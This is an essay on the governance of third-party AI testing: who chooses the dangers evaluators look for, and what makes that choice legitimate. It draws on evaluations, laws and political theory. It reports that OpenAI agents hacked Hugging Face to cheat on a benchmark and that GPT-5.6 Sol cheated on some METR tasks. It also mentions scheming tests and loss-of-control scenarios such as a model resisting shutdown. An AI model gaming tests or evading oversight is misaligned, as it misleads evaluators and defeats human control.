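# Who decides which serious AI misuses and failures independent testers check for, and what would make that choice legitimate

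## The question, and how outside testing of AI works

In third-party testing of artificial intelligence, a body outside the company that built an AI model examines the model or the company's safety practices. Most of this testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer, so they can be misused or fail in more ways than any tester can check. Testers therefore work from a list, written or not, of the misuses and failures worth checking for, and somebody has to decide what is on it.

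Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, raised the problem in March 2024. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) is for the most part a general case for outside testing. Near the end, though, Anthropic turned to developers who publish their models for anyone to download, and to the question of who should say when that is too dangerous. It described itself as "not an impartial actor" here, since it mainly develops models that it keeps under its own control. It also wrote that it lacked the legitimacy (the right to set rules that others have reason to follow) to say what should be acceptable in openly released models. The argument around that admission takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

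1. More capable models may turn out to enable serious misuse or cause catastrophic accidents. If they do, developers will have to change what they release openly.
2. Any restriction on open release depends on broad agreement about which misuses and which model behaviours are unacceptable.
3. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the answer and lacks the standing to give it.
4. So third parties whom people trust should define a "narrow and serious set" of misuses and adverse behaviours, and testers should apply it to open and closed models alike.

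Anthropic stressed the "if" at the start, and thought that the vast majority of AI systems of the day, perhaps all of them, were safe to release openly. The weak point in the argument comes later, because showing that Anthropic should not decide does not show that a testing organisation may. An organisation with no models to sell avoids one objection, but that does not give it a right to set rules for everyone else. Anthropic is also vague about who should decide, saying that the set of misuses and failures should come from the third parties who test "or other trusted entities". That wording would allow testers to write their own list or to receive one from a legislature, which would put them in a very different position.

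When Anthropic said it lacked the legitimacy to choose the tests, it was referring only to openly released models. But it wanted closed models to face the same tests, and it is hard to see how a company unfit to choose them for its rivals' models could be fit to choose them for its own.

Anthropic's reasons for wanting a "narrow" list were practical. Every mandatory test is a burden, large companies carry burdens more easily than small ones, and rules are hard to remove once passed. A long list would also raise the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. These are decent reasons for a short list, but they do not help anyone choose what goes on it. Early in the same post, Anthropic named national security, election integrity and harmful discrimination as matters that need outside oversight, but its examples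 of tests that would already help covered biological weapons and complex cyberattacks. Someone who worries mainly about discrimination and someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics can both agree to "narrow and serious" and still want entirely different lists.

### Misuse and adverse behaviour, open and closed models

Misuse means that a person uses a model to do serious harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon faster. Adverse behaviour is harmful conduct by the model that nobody asked for. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's internal AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The same hack, requiring the same skills, would have been misuse if a criminal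 had told the agents to do it, because a human would have wanted the harm.

Testers checking for misuse examine what a model can do for someone who asks, while those checking for adverse behaviour examine what it does when no one has asked. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* similarly separates evaluations of capability from evaluations that look for problematic behaviour, and adds a third kind that assesses a company's safety protocols. Developers also respond differently to the two kinds of finding. They may make a model that is very capable in hacking or biology decline certain requests from the general public, but if a model lies or acts outside its assignment, they may disclose this or postpone the release.

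Users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer runs, so the developer can filter requests, check who the customers are, and withdraw the model. An open-weight model, often called "open source", is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that a third party can fairly easily fine-tune an open model, that is, train it further on data they choose, for phishing or offensive hacking. Testing an open-weight model as released therefore doesn't show what it will do after someone else retrains it. For this reason, a rule that looks neutral can burden developers of open models much more than developers of closed ones, and the industry was still fighting over such rules in 2026.

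### What a tester does in one assessment

In an assessment, the developer grants access, the tester runs tests, and someone publishes a report. For example, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its findings on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). Under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its answers. METR ran five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest in AI research and development and a set of problems in conceptual argument. It then drafted a summary for the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

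METR tried to find out whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It said that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it had not assessed the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its developers intend). Someone who knew only that an independent body had tested Opus 5.5 before release would know very little about which dangers it had looked for.

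The terms of access vary a good deal. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

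Outside testers often have little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model named Astra but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days.

In one of the more generous arrangements, Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But better access for testers does not always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most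 of the evidence METR found most informative.

Some outside assessors run few tests or none. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes between generating facts, such as by measuring a model's hacking ability, and analysing evidence the developer has already gathered. He suspects that third parties will need to generate only a small share of the facts that matter, and doubts that the same organisation should always do both jobs. An assessor doing either job needs to know which dangers to look for.

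### Who tests now, and on whose terms

The best-known private testers are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes them as part of a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that assess capabilities and risks and flag bad behaviour. Their focus differs. Much of METR's recent work concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Apollo is known for tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal against the wishes of the people overseeing it. Transluce has announced an evaluation related to mental health, which a list limited to weapons and cyberattacks would leave out.

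Two government bodies matter most: the UK AI Security Institute and a small centre in the US Commerce Department. Most sources call the US centre CAISI, for Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2024, when both bodies were still "AI Safety Institutes", they carried out their first joint test of a model before its release, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the test covered biology, cyber and software capabilities. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. Anthropic took part under a voluntary agreement.

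Two years later the work is still mostly voluntary, and the American centre is weaker. It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). No law requires developers to submit to outside evaluation, NPR reported in September 2026, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models, which Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described as a voluntary scheme for testing one kind of risk, hacking capabilities. The public could not check that description because the White House had not released the text, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

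Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the accord's four voluntary commitments, one of which is to have an external party assess the company's safety practices. As the newsletter describes them, none of the four specifies a danger to test for.

In practice, developers and testers mostly decide between themselves, in each agreement, which misuses and failures to test for. The developer has more bargaining power because it can limit the tester's access or end the arrangement. Whoever funds the tester may also influence the choice.

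### Four decisions that people run together

People discussing "independent testing" often merge four separate decisions: which misuses and failures to test for, how to test for each one, who does the testing, and what follows from a result. A testing program can get one of these right and another badly wrong.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the method matters, even when the model, the tester and the subject of the test stay the same. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human would need. On some attempts the model did things that METR classed as cheating. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its own test, if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task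 Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

A finding also doesn't determine what should be done about it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set in advance. No measurement can settle whether crossing such a threshold should delay a release, trigger more safeguards or merely be noted in a document.

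In 2026 the choice of tester got most of the attention. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported a race to become the accepted evaluators and said some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing groups too close to the top companies. In September, California passed two laws that regulate who may audit AI systems and create a voluntary official status called "independent verification organisation". The laws do not require any developer to undergo an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

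Evaluators have focused on the same decision. More than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets five conditions on independence, expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation and access. The signatories want several organisations working "across a range of priority risk areas", but none of the five conditions specifies who picks those areas.

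That omission matters because the other decisions all depend on the list. If biological weapons are on it, the tester must measure how much a model would help a determined person, which requires biologists. It may also require a government, since some national security questions involve classified knowledge, as Anthropic noted in 2024. If the entry is a model deceiving its developer, the tester instead needs transcripts of the model's work, and perhaps interviews with the staff who trained it. The remedies differ too. Refusals and customer checks can keep the public from using a closed model's dangerous capability, but they do little about a model that oversteps its instructions inside the developer's own network.

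A harm missing from the list is also harder to notice than a bad test. Rivals can criticize a poor test of hacking ability and propose a better one. But when nobody has listed a harm, there is no result to criticize, and the public may well take the lack of results as a sign of safety.

What testers can measure also influences, to some extent, which misuses and failures go on the list. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Whoever writes the list will be tempted to favor problems that testers already know how to measure, so one of the most serious fears about AI could be left off because it is hard to measure.

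## What would make the list legitimate

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the first sense if it has the right to rule, and in the second if people widely believe that it has that right. It is less confusing to call the second sense acceptance. A list of dangers can be popular without giving any developer a reason to follow it, and it can deserve compliance even while half the industry complains about it. Polls can measure acceptance but not the right to rule, which is usually what people disagree about when they argue over legitimacy.

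Buchanan and Keohane define ruling as issuing rules and attaching penalties to breaking them or benefits to keeping them, so whether a "right to rule" applies to a list of tests depends on what consequences the list has. When METR and a developer privately agree on five tasks, METR needs no more authority than any researcher choosing a topic. That changes once a licence or a release date depends on the results. It will change in Illinois in 2028, when a state law begins to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits concerned with catastrophic risk.

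Suppose a developer is convinced that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, and that testing for this wastes two weeks. If the list is only advice, the developer has no reason to follow advice it thinks is bad. If the list is legitimate, the developer has what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to run the test, one that doesn't depend on the merits of the particular rule. Club members who have agreed to the rules have the same kind of reason to follow a rule they dislike. This reason need not be conclusive, and it is weaker than the duty to obey that philosophers often attach to states. But the list must give developers at least this much reason to comply, since every developer will think some entry on it is a mistake.

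### What surveys show about acceptance

Polls show strong support for the general idea of outside testing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite two polls of Americans. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, nine in ten supported guardrails for AI, and 86% favoured holding developers to "independent safety standards" even if AI development slowed. In a 2025 Fathom poll, 56% trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop the guardrails, 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations (IVOs), and 70% thought them an important first step. The paper quotes only fragments of the questions and gives no sample sizes. In a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey in California, roughly three in four people said the government should require testing of advanced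 models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, which also omits the sample and the exact question.

Fathom campaigns for IVOs, and its 67% is probably the least informative of these numbers. Few people can have had an opinion about IVOs before a pollster described one, so their answers depend heavily on the description. Quinnipiac asked a better question because it mentioned a downside, slower development. But someone happy to wait for the next model might feel differently about losing a free one they already run. Fathom's 56% bears most directly on who should set the rules, but it is a modest majority, and respondents may have had quite different ideas of whom the experts should be independent from.

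None of the poll questions, as reported, asked people which dangers to test for. The 86% could include both a parent worried about chatbots encouraging self-harm and an official worried about nerve agents, so these polls don't show public agreement on any particular list.

### Legitimate to whom

A regulator usually has to satisfy several groups at once, which Black calls legitimacy communities in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*. A list of AI dangers has at least four such communities.

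The general public suffers if the list omits an important danger, and gets products late or not at all if the list is too long. The developers bound by the list pay for the tests and may have to postpone a release. Both groups have established ways to make themselves heard, though developers have better ones. Developers and users of open-weight models are more scattered. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has no contract with any tester, and may hear about the list only when the next version of its model doesn't come out.

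A list written in Washington or Sacramento would also affect people abroad, because it would influence which models they can download and which dangers anyone has checked for. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes a similar problem as a loss of "congruence" between the people who make a decision and the people who live with it. Its example is the interest rate set by Germany's central bank, which could be legitimate in Germany and still put people out of work in France, where nobody had authorised it. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, Jefferson Public Radio reported, but in doing so they did not agree to let one country choose which dangers to test for.

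These groups also want different things. Black sorts the usual demands on regulators into claims about constitutionality (fair procedure and conformity with written norms), justice, performance and democracy. Demands for expertise often conflict with demands for representation, and Black concludes that no organisation can be completely legitimate to everyone. ICANN, which regulates the internet's domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures in response to rival demands and, according to one account Black cites, ended up with little legitimacy from anyone. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry, tries to contain the conflict by dividing votes among social, environmental and economic chambers.

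A panel of virologists and security researchers would run into the same trouble. Defence officials might find it competent while civil rights groups found it unrepresentative, and enlarging it could satisfy the civil rights groups but make defence officials doubt its competence. So anyone who calls a list legitimate needs to specify to whom and on what grounds. Scharpf similarly treats legitimacy as relational rather than as a fixed property of a policy. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, goes further and does not assume that legitimacy means democracy. He argues that its requirements depend on the communities that must accept the institution, together with wider social norms.

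Black's account is of limited help in judging a list because, as she says explicitly, it is not normative. It explains how regulators win acceptance, including by manipulating what people expect of them. A well-funded campaign by developers could make a list acceptable nearly everywhere without giving anyone the right to impose it.

### Reasons for accepting a list

Black draws on Mark Suchman's 1995 work on organisations to distinguish three grounds of acceptance. Pragmatic acceptance rests on self-interest, as when a developer supports a list because a clean report helps it sell to banks. Moral acceptance rests on a judgement that the aims or procedures are right. Cognitive acceptance occurs when people cannot really imagine an alternative. Pragmatic acceptance is the most fragile and cognitive acceptance the most durable, but people rarely state, let alone examine, the assumptions behind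 cognitive acceptance. This is a particular hazard for lists of AI dangers. Anthropic was already using biological weapons and cyberattacks as its examples in 2024, and testers have since built up staff and methods for them. Both may well belong on any sensible list, but after enough years people could accept them out of habit and question only newer additions.

Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy is the usual starting point for asking what might justify a list, rather than what explains its popularity. Input legitimacy requires binding decisions to express the preferences of the governed, while output legitimacy requires them to serve the common interest and solve problems that people can't solve alone. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput", the quality of the process in between, including whether decision-makers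 are accountable, open and willing to consult.

It is hard to justify a list of rare catastrophes by its results. If ten years pass without an engineered pandemic, the testing may have helped prevent one, or the models may never have been dangerous in that way, so supporters and critics will both think they were right. It is also hard to justify the list by voters' input, since no electorate has voted on whether testers should look for deception before discrimination. A body that writes a list will therefore be tempted to justify it by good procedure, such as consultations and published minutes.

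Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, warns that good procedure does not make up for weak participation or poor results, although good results may make up for weak participation, and strong participation may legitimate a policy that works badly. Bad procedure can discredit both the participation and the results. When charges of nepotism and abusive contracting brought down the European Commission under Jacques Santer in 1999, the scandal also obscured what the Commission had achieved. Similarly, if a list-writer were caught taking favours from a developer, the scandal could discredit its list even if every entry were sound.

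Buchanan and Keohane take up a harder case, institutions such as the World Trade Organization that make rules across borders with no world government above them. They reject three simple tests of legitimacy. Consent by states is not enough, because many states are tyrannies and cannot confer legitimacy they lack. They presume that consent by democratic states is necessary, but it is not sufficient, because weak states often cannot realistically refuse and outsiders who are affected have no vote. Global democracy would remedy this, but no global public or political structure exists to support it.

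They ask instead that the institution have the continuing consent of democratic states, not persist in serious injustice, deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better, and act in line with its professed aims and procedures. They also ask it to justify its controversial policies publicly and give outsiders enough information to challenge its goals as well as its performance, because outsiders can seldom check the other conditions directly.

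Most of this applies to an international list of AI dangers, but it applies less well to a national one. Buchanan and Keohane relax the demand for democracy because democracy is unavailable at the global level. It is available in California or France, so a private body that writes a binding list for one country can't use that justification.

### A checklist

Someone judging a list, or writing one, can put these theories to work as seven questions.

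1. Authority: who gave this body the job of choosing the dangers, and can the people affected trace that decision to someone they can remove? Permission to do one job does not extend to the next. Black cites an argument that ICANN is a legitimate technical coordinator but not a legitimate maker of broader policy, and an excellent tester of hacking skills may be in the same position. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for what needs independent evaluation, and would not let IVOs decide by themselves which risks warrant regulation.
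2. Participation: could the people who would suffer the harms, and those who would bear the cost of the tests, change a draft before it became final? Public assemblies that rank AI risks are one method.
3. Public reasons: has the body explained each entry, and each major omission, in terms that someone with different values could assess? Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedures of administrative law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites responses. A biological test must keep some of its contents secret, but the case for having the test can usually be public.
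4. Competence: do the authors know enough about the harms and the models to separate a plausible danger from a frightening story?
5. Impartiality: what does each author stand to gain or lose, whether money, access, a future job or the vindication of a long-held view? Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on California's frontier AI law, disclose that one of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The moves don't prove bias, but readers can take them into account. Money is not the only concern, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, because evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and ideas about risk.
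6. Accountability: who can impose a cost on the authors for doing the job badly, by what standard, and with what information? The World Bank was highly accountable, Buchanan and Keohane note, but to its biggest donors. A list-writer that answered promptly to three large developers would have the same defect.
7. Revision: is there a date for review, and can an outsider force an earlier one? Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave society exposed. A list that is easy to amend makes it less risky to act early.

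Few real lists will do well on every question, partly because doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. Wider participation, for example, can slow the experts down. Buchanan and Keohane treat their three substantive criteria as matters of degree, so an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of them and meets them better. It seems right to judge these lists the same way, and to set a higher standard when more depends on the list. An institution that falls short may still deserve reform rather than rejection.

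Secrecy is a special case because it prevents people from answering the other questions. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need, much as a buyer suspects a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it. The White House's unpublished testing framework came from an elected administration, which supports its claim to authority, but outsiders could not tell whether its choice of dangers was competent or impartial.

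### Agreement among people who disagree

People may not need to share the same values for any of this, though it would be easier if they did. The philosopher John Rawls (1989), in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, held that people with different moral outlooks may still agree on a political conception of justice, because each can support it from within their own outlook. He called this an overlapping consensus.

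Rawls was writing about the basis of a constitutional democracy, a much larger matter than a testing programme, but his idea of an overlapping consensus seems to apply here too. If a model could help someone engineer a pandemic, a utilitarian would object to the deaths, a religious believer to the destruction of sacred life, and a libertarian to an attack on people who consented to nothing. They can agree that someone should check for this ability without settling their differences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's more modest idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" may fit even better. In such an agreement, people settle a particular question and leave the underlying principles open.

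It still matters why people support a test. Rawls (1987) argued in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that an arrangement based only on individual or group interests is a mere modus vivendi, which lasts only as long as circumstances happen to favour it. A developer that supports a test because its rivals will fail it, for example, will probably withdraw its support when its own model fails. People who support the test because they think mass killing is intolerable don't have that reason to drop it.

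People with very different values could plausibly agree on some entries, but they may be agreeing on little more than a name. "Loss of control" could mean a model that copies itself to outside servers and resists shutdown, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark, or a society that gradually hands its decisions over to machines. Three people could vote for the entry, each with a different one of these in mind, and one test could not satisfy them all.

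Even if they do mean the same thing, they still have to decide how bad a result must be before anyone acts on it. They must decide, for example, whether one attempt to evade oversight in ten thousand contrived trials is alarming. They also have to set priorities, because outside testers often have only days with a model. If they put biological weapons first and deception second, deception may not get tested at all. Some of the disagreement is about facts rather than values. Almost everyone thinks human extinction would be intolerable, but people differ enormously on whether any current model could contribute to it, so they can still disagree about whether that risk is worth a week of testing.

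Omissions are the most serious difficulty. If an entry needs support from every outlook, each outlook has a veto, and harms that fall mainly on one group will tend to be left out. Scharpf notes that government by consensus has a related weakness, since the search for agreement may block any effective solution when preferences conflict. A list built this way would probably include pandemics and omit biased hiring software. Kalkar and colleagues object to that outcome because, in their view, centring evaluation on catastrophic risk puts a developer-defined agenda ahead of known and more common harms.

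Their objection is a good one against anyone who presents a catastrophe-only list as neutral, but it doesn't follow that every serious harm belongs on the same list. Buchanan and Keohane criticise "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. A tester doesn't have to examine hiring software just because it could, especially where a regulator for discrimination already exists and does its job. The critic has to show that this list is the right place for the harm, and the people who wrote the list have to show that some other body is actually dealing with it. Overlapping consensus is a good reason to put a danger on the list, but a lack of consensus is a poor reason to leave one off, because it doesn't settle either of those questions.

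Some disagreement will remain whichever entries the list includes. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people can support an institution that falls short of their own ideal, provided they are willing to accept less than what they think best. A group that wanted tests for discrimination and lost has some reason to accept the list if it got a real hearing, can read why it lost, and can raise the matter again when it has new evidence. It has much less reason if the companies under test chose the people who turned it down.

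## Choosing who writes the list

There is "little agreement around key risks and how they might arise", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The choice of who writes the list will therefore affect which dangers it includes. The plausible candidates are developers, testers, legislatures, executive agencies, standards bodies and assemblies of ordinary citizens.

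### Developers

Developers were the first to write the list, more or less by default. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable without further safeguards. Each company would set its own thresholds and was supposed to take advice from outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, but nobody could overrule it.

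Letting a developer write the list has advantages. The developer sees a new ability before anyone else and can add a danger to the list the same week, without a consultation or a vote. It also has the logs, staff and computers to find out whether the danger is real.

A developer that decides which dangers count has a conflict of interest, because it is also deciding which of its own products might be delayed. For example, Anthropic set the warning threshold that METR's reviewers thought its models might have crossed, and Anthropic would also decide what crossing it meant. The reviewers thought the risk was low, but Anthropic would have had the same freedom if they had thought it was high.

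Several American states have since turned promises of this kind into legal duties. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois has added the annual audit that begins in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026). These laws have changed who checks a company's promises more than who chooses them. The Illinois auditor will examine whether a company followed its own safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could presumably pass by keeping to it. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, a bill taken up in July 2026, defines the catastrophes that worried senators, but each large developer would still define the thresholds for deciding whether a model could cause one.

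### Testers

The UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that third-party evaluators often have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for".

The institute also explained its own choice. It looked for the risks with the greatest potential for harm, using an interim international scientific report as a guide, and favoured areas where a government has special expertise or where it would not duplicate others' work. That led it to chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on individuals and society, systems that act on their own in ways that might limit human oversight, and the strength of developers' safeguards. Within a year it had widened the work on society to include criminal misuse and social destabilisation.

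This is a sensible way to choose, and few other testers have explained their reasons so fully. Good reasons alone don't give the institute the right to choose for everyone else, but at the time it hardly needed that right, because companies took part voluntarily and the institute thought the science too immature for its results to certify any model as safe. Although the institute is independent of OpenAI, it is part of the British government and therefore not independent of ministers.

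HB 628, a bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025, would give more weight to the tester's choice of risks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, whose paper compares American laws and bills on outside testing, the state attorney general would offer a voluntary licence to testers that are independent of the AI industry and use rigorous methods. Each tester would pick the risks it assesses. The attorney general could revoke the licence if a tester lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete but, by their account, not for picking trivial risks.

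Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, gives the best case for leaving testers some freedom. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so nobody should try to write perfect, permanent rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Such competition might well reveal dangers that a single official list would miss. However, the federal bill he was praising has Congress, rather than the verifier, name the risk.

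Judging verifiers by outcomes keeps them careful when harms are common, because repeated misses would soon discredit them. But for engineered pandemics, a careless verifier and a careful one will probably have identical records for years. If licensing is voluntary, a developer worried about one result could also hire a licensed tester that specialises in something else, and still advertise that a state-approved body had examined its model.

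### Legislatures

A legislature has authority that testers lack, because it can impose a duty on a company that objects and voters can remove legislators. A comparison based mainly on Kalkar and colleagues shows that American legislatures have used this authority in quite different ways.

| Law or bill | Stage in late 2026 | Who names the dangers | Who approves the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, as a voluntary pilot | The state, through risk and harm standards | Department of Consumer Protection |
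| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | The legislature ("catastrophic risk"), with details in each developer's plan | No one; developers hire a competent and financially independent auditor |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | In negotiation between the two chambers | The legislature names categories; developers set thresholds | The attorney general would publish standards |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced | Each licensed tester | Attorney general |
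| Federal FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced | Congress ("catastrophic risk") | Department of Commerce |

Connecticut's pilot has the broadest remit of the enacted laws. Up to five verification organisations will assess AI systems against the state's own standards. Kalkar and colleagues do not describe these standards as limited to catastrophes. Companies volunteer, and those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

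The Massachusetts text, *Senate No. 3178*, is the most explicit about what it covers. Its definition includes a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage to property. The drafters also made some exclusions, including lawful activity of the federal government. Excluding that activity is a political decision that a panel of biologists should not make.

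Senator Rush proposed the testing requirement in an amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026). Outside evaluators would examine a large developer's models for each category of catastrophe at least every 120 days. They would also assess whether the models could automate AI research, and report whether they disagreed with the developer's estimate of each risk. The attorney general would explore whether to license evaluators for harms short of catastrophe.

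Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Testers licensed through the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months. Kalkar and colleagues write that CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, would develop frameworks and standards for the evaluations. Congress would therefore name the danger and leave officials to work out how to test for it.

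Later proposals would give officials more to decide. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, compares a revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. If Congress doesn't list the grounds for refusing a release, the officials with that power will soon develop their own.

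Legislators have mostly chosen similar dangers. All the American bills examined in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over AI. Legislators may have agreed because these are the right dangers, or because they listened to the same people. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, said that the Illinois requirements mirror testing that leading companies already do voluntarily, according to a news report reposted by SoylentNews. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill. Although a vote gives a list authority, legislators can approve a list that the industry largely wrote.

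Legislatures can at least address different harms in separate laws. In 2025, lawmakers put testing requirements into two bills, one on discriminatory AI decisions and one on catastrophic events, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A tester with a single contract and ten days of access can't separate the harms this way.

### Executive agencies

An agency can hire biologists, read classified intelligence and act without waiting for a vote. With only about five frontier developers to cover, there may also be little need for a private testing industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that government-run assessments could then be faster and more independent. It also warns that a requirement to pass an agency's check binds developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. CAISI would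 struggle to keep up on its small budget.

Agencies' other weakness is that they work for politicians, which more money would not change. In 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on performance, cost and security, which any prospective user might want to know about. It also tested how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The Trump administration had called for that kind of evaluation in its AI Action Plan a couple of months earlier.

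Checking whether models repeat Beijing's claims is reasonable, since a widely used model could spread a government's falsehoods to many people. But a test built from those claims cannot detect a model that repeats Washington's. The administration chose a danger that foreign rivals were far more likely to present than American companies, so the choice of what to measure could be biased even if CAISI's measurements were accurate.

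In May 2026, President Trump cancelled a plan to give the government power to vet frontier models, amid fears that it might hobble innovation, according to a report on SoylentNews. In June, however, the administration went beyond choosing tests to restricting access to models. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

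No legislature could have moved that fast, and nobody would want to wait for one if a model were about to help someone shut down a power grid. But when a company is forced to withdraw a model, other developers don't learn from that alone which danger to test for next time. They might have learned it from the voluntary framework, but The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

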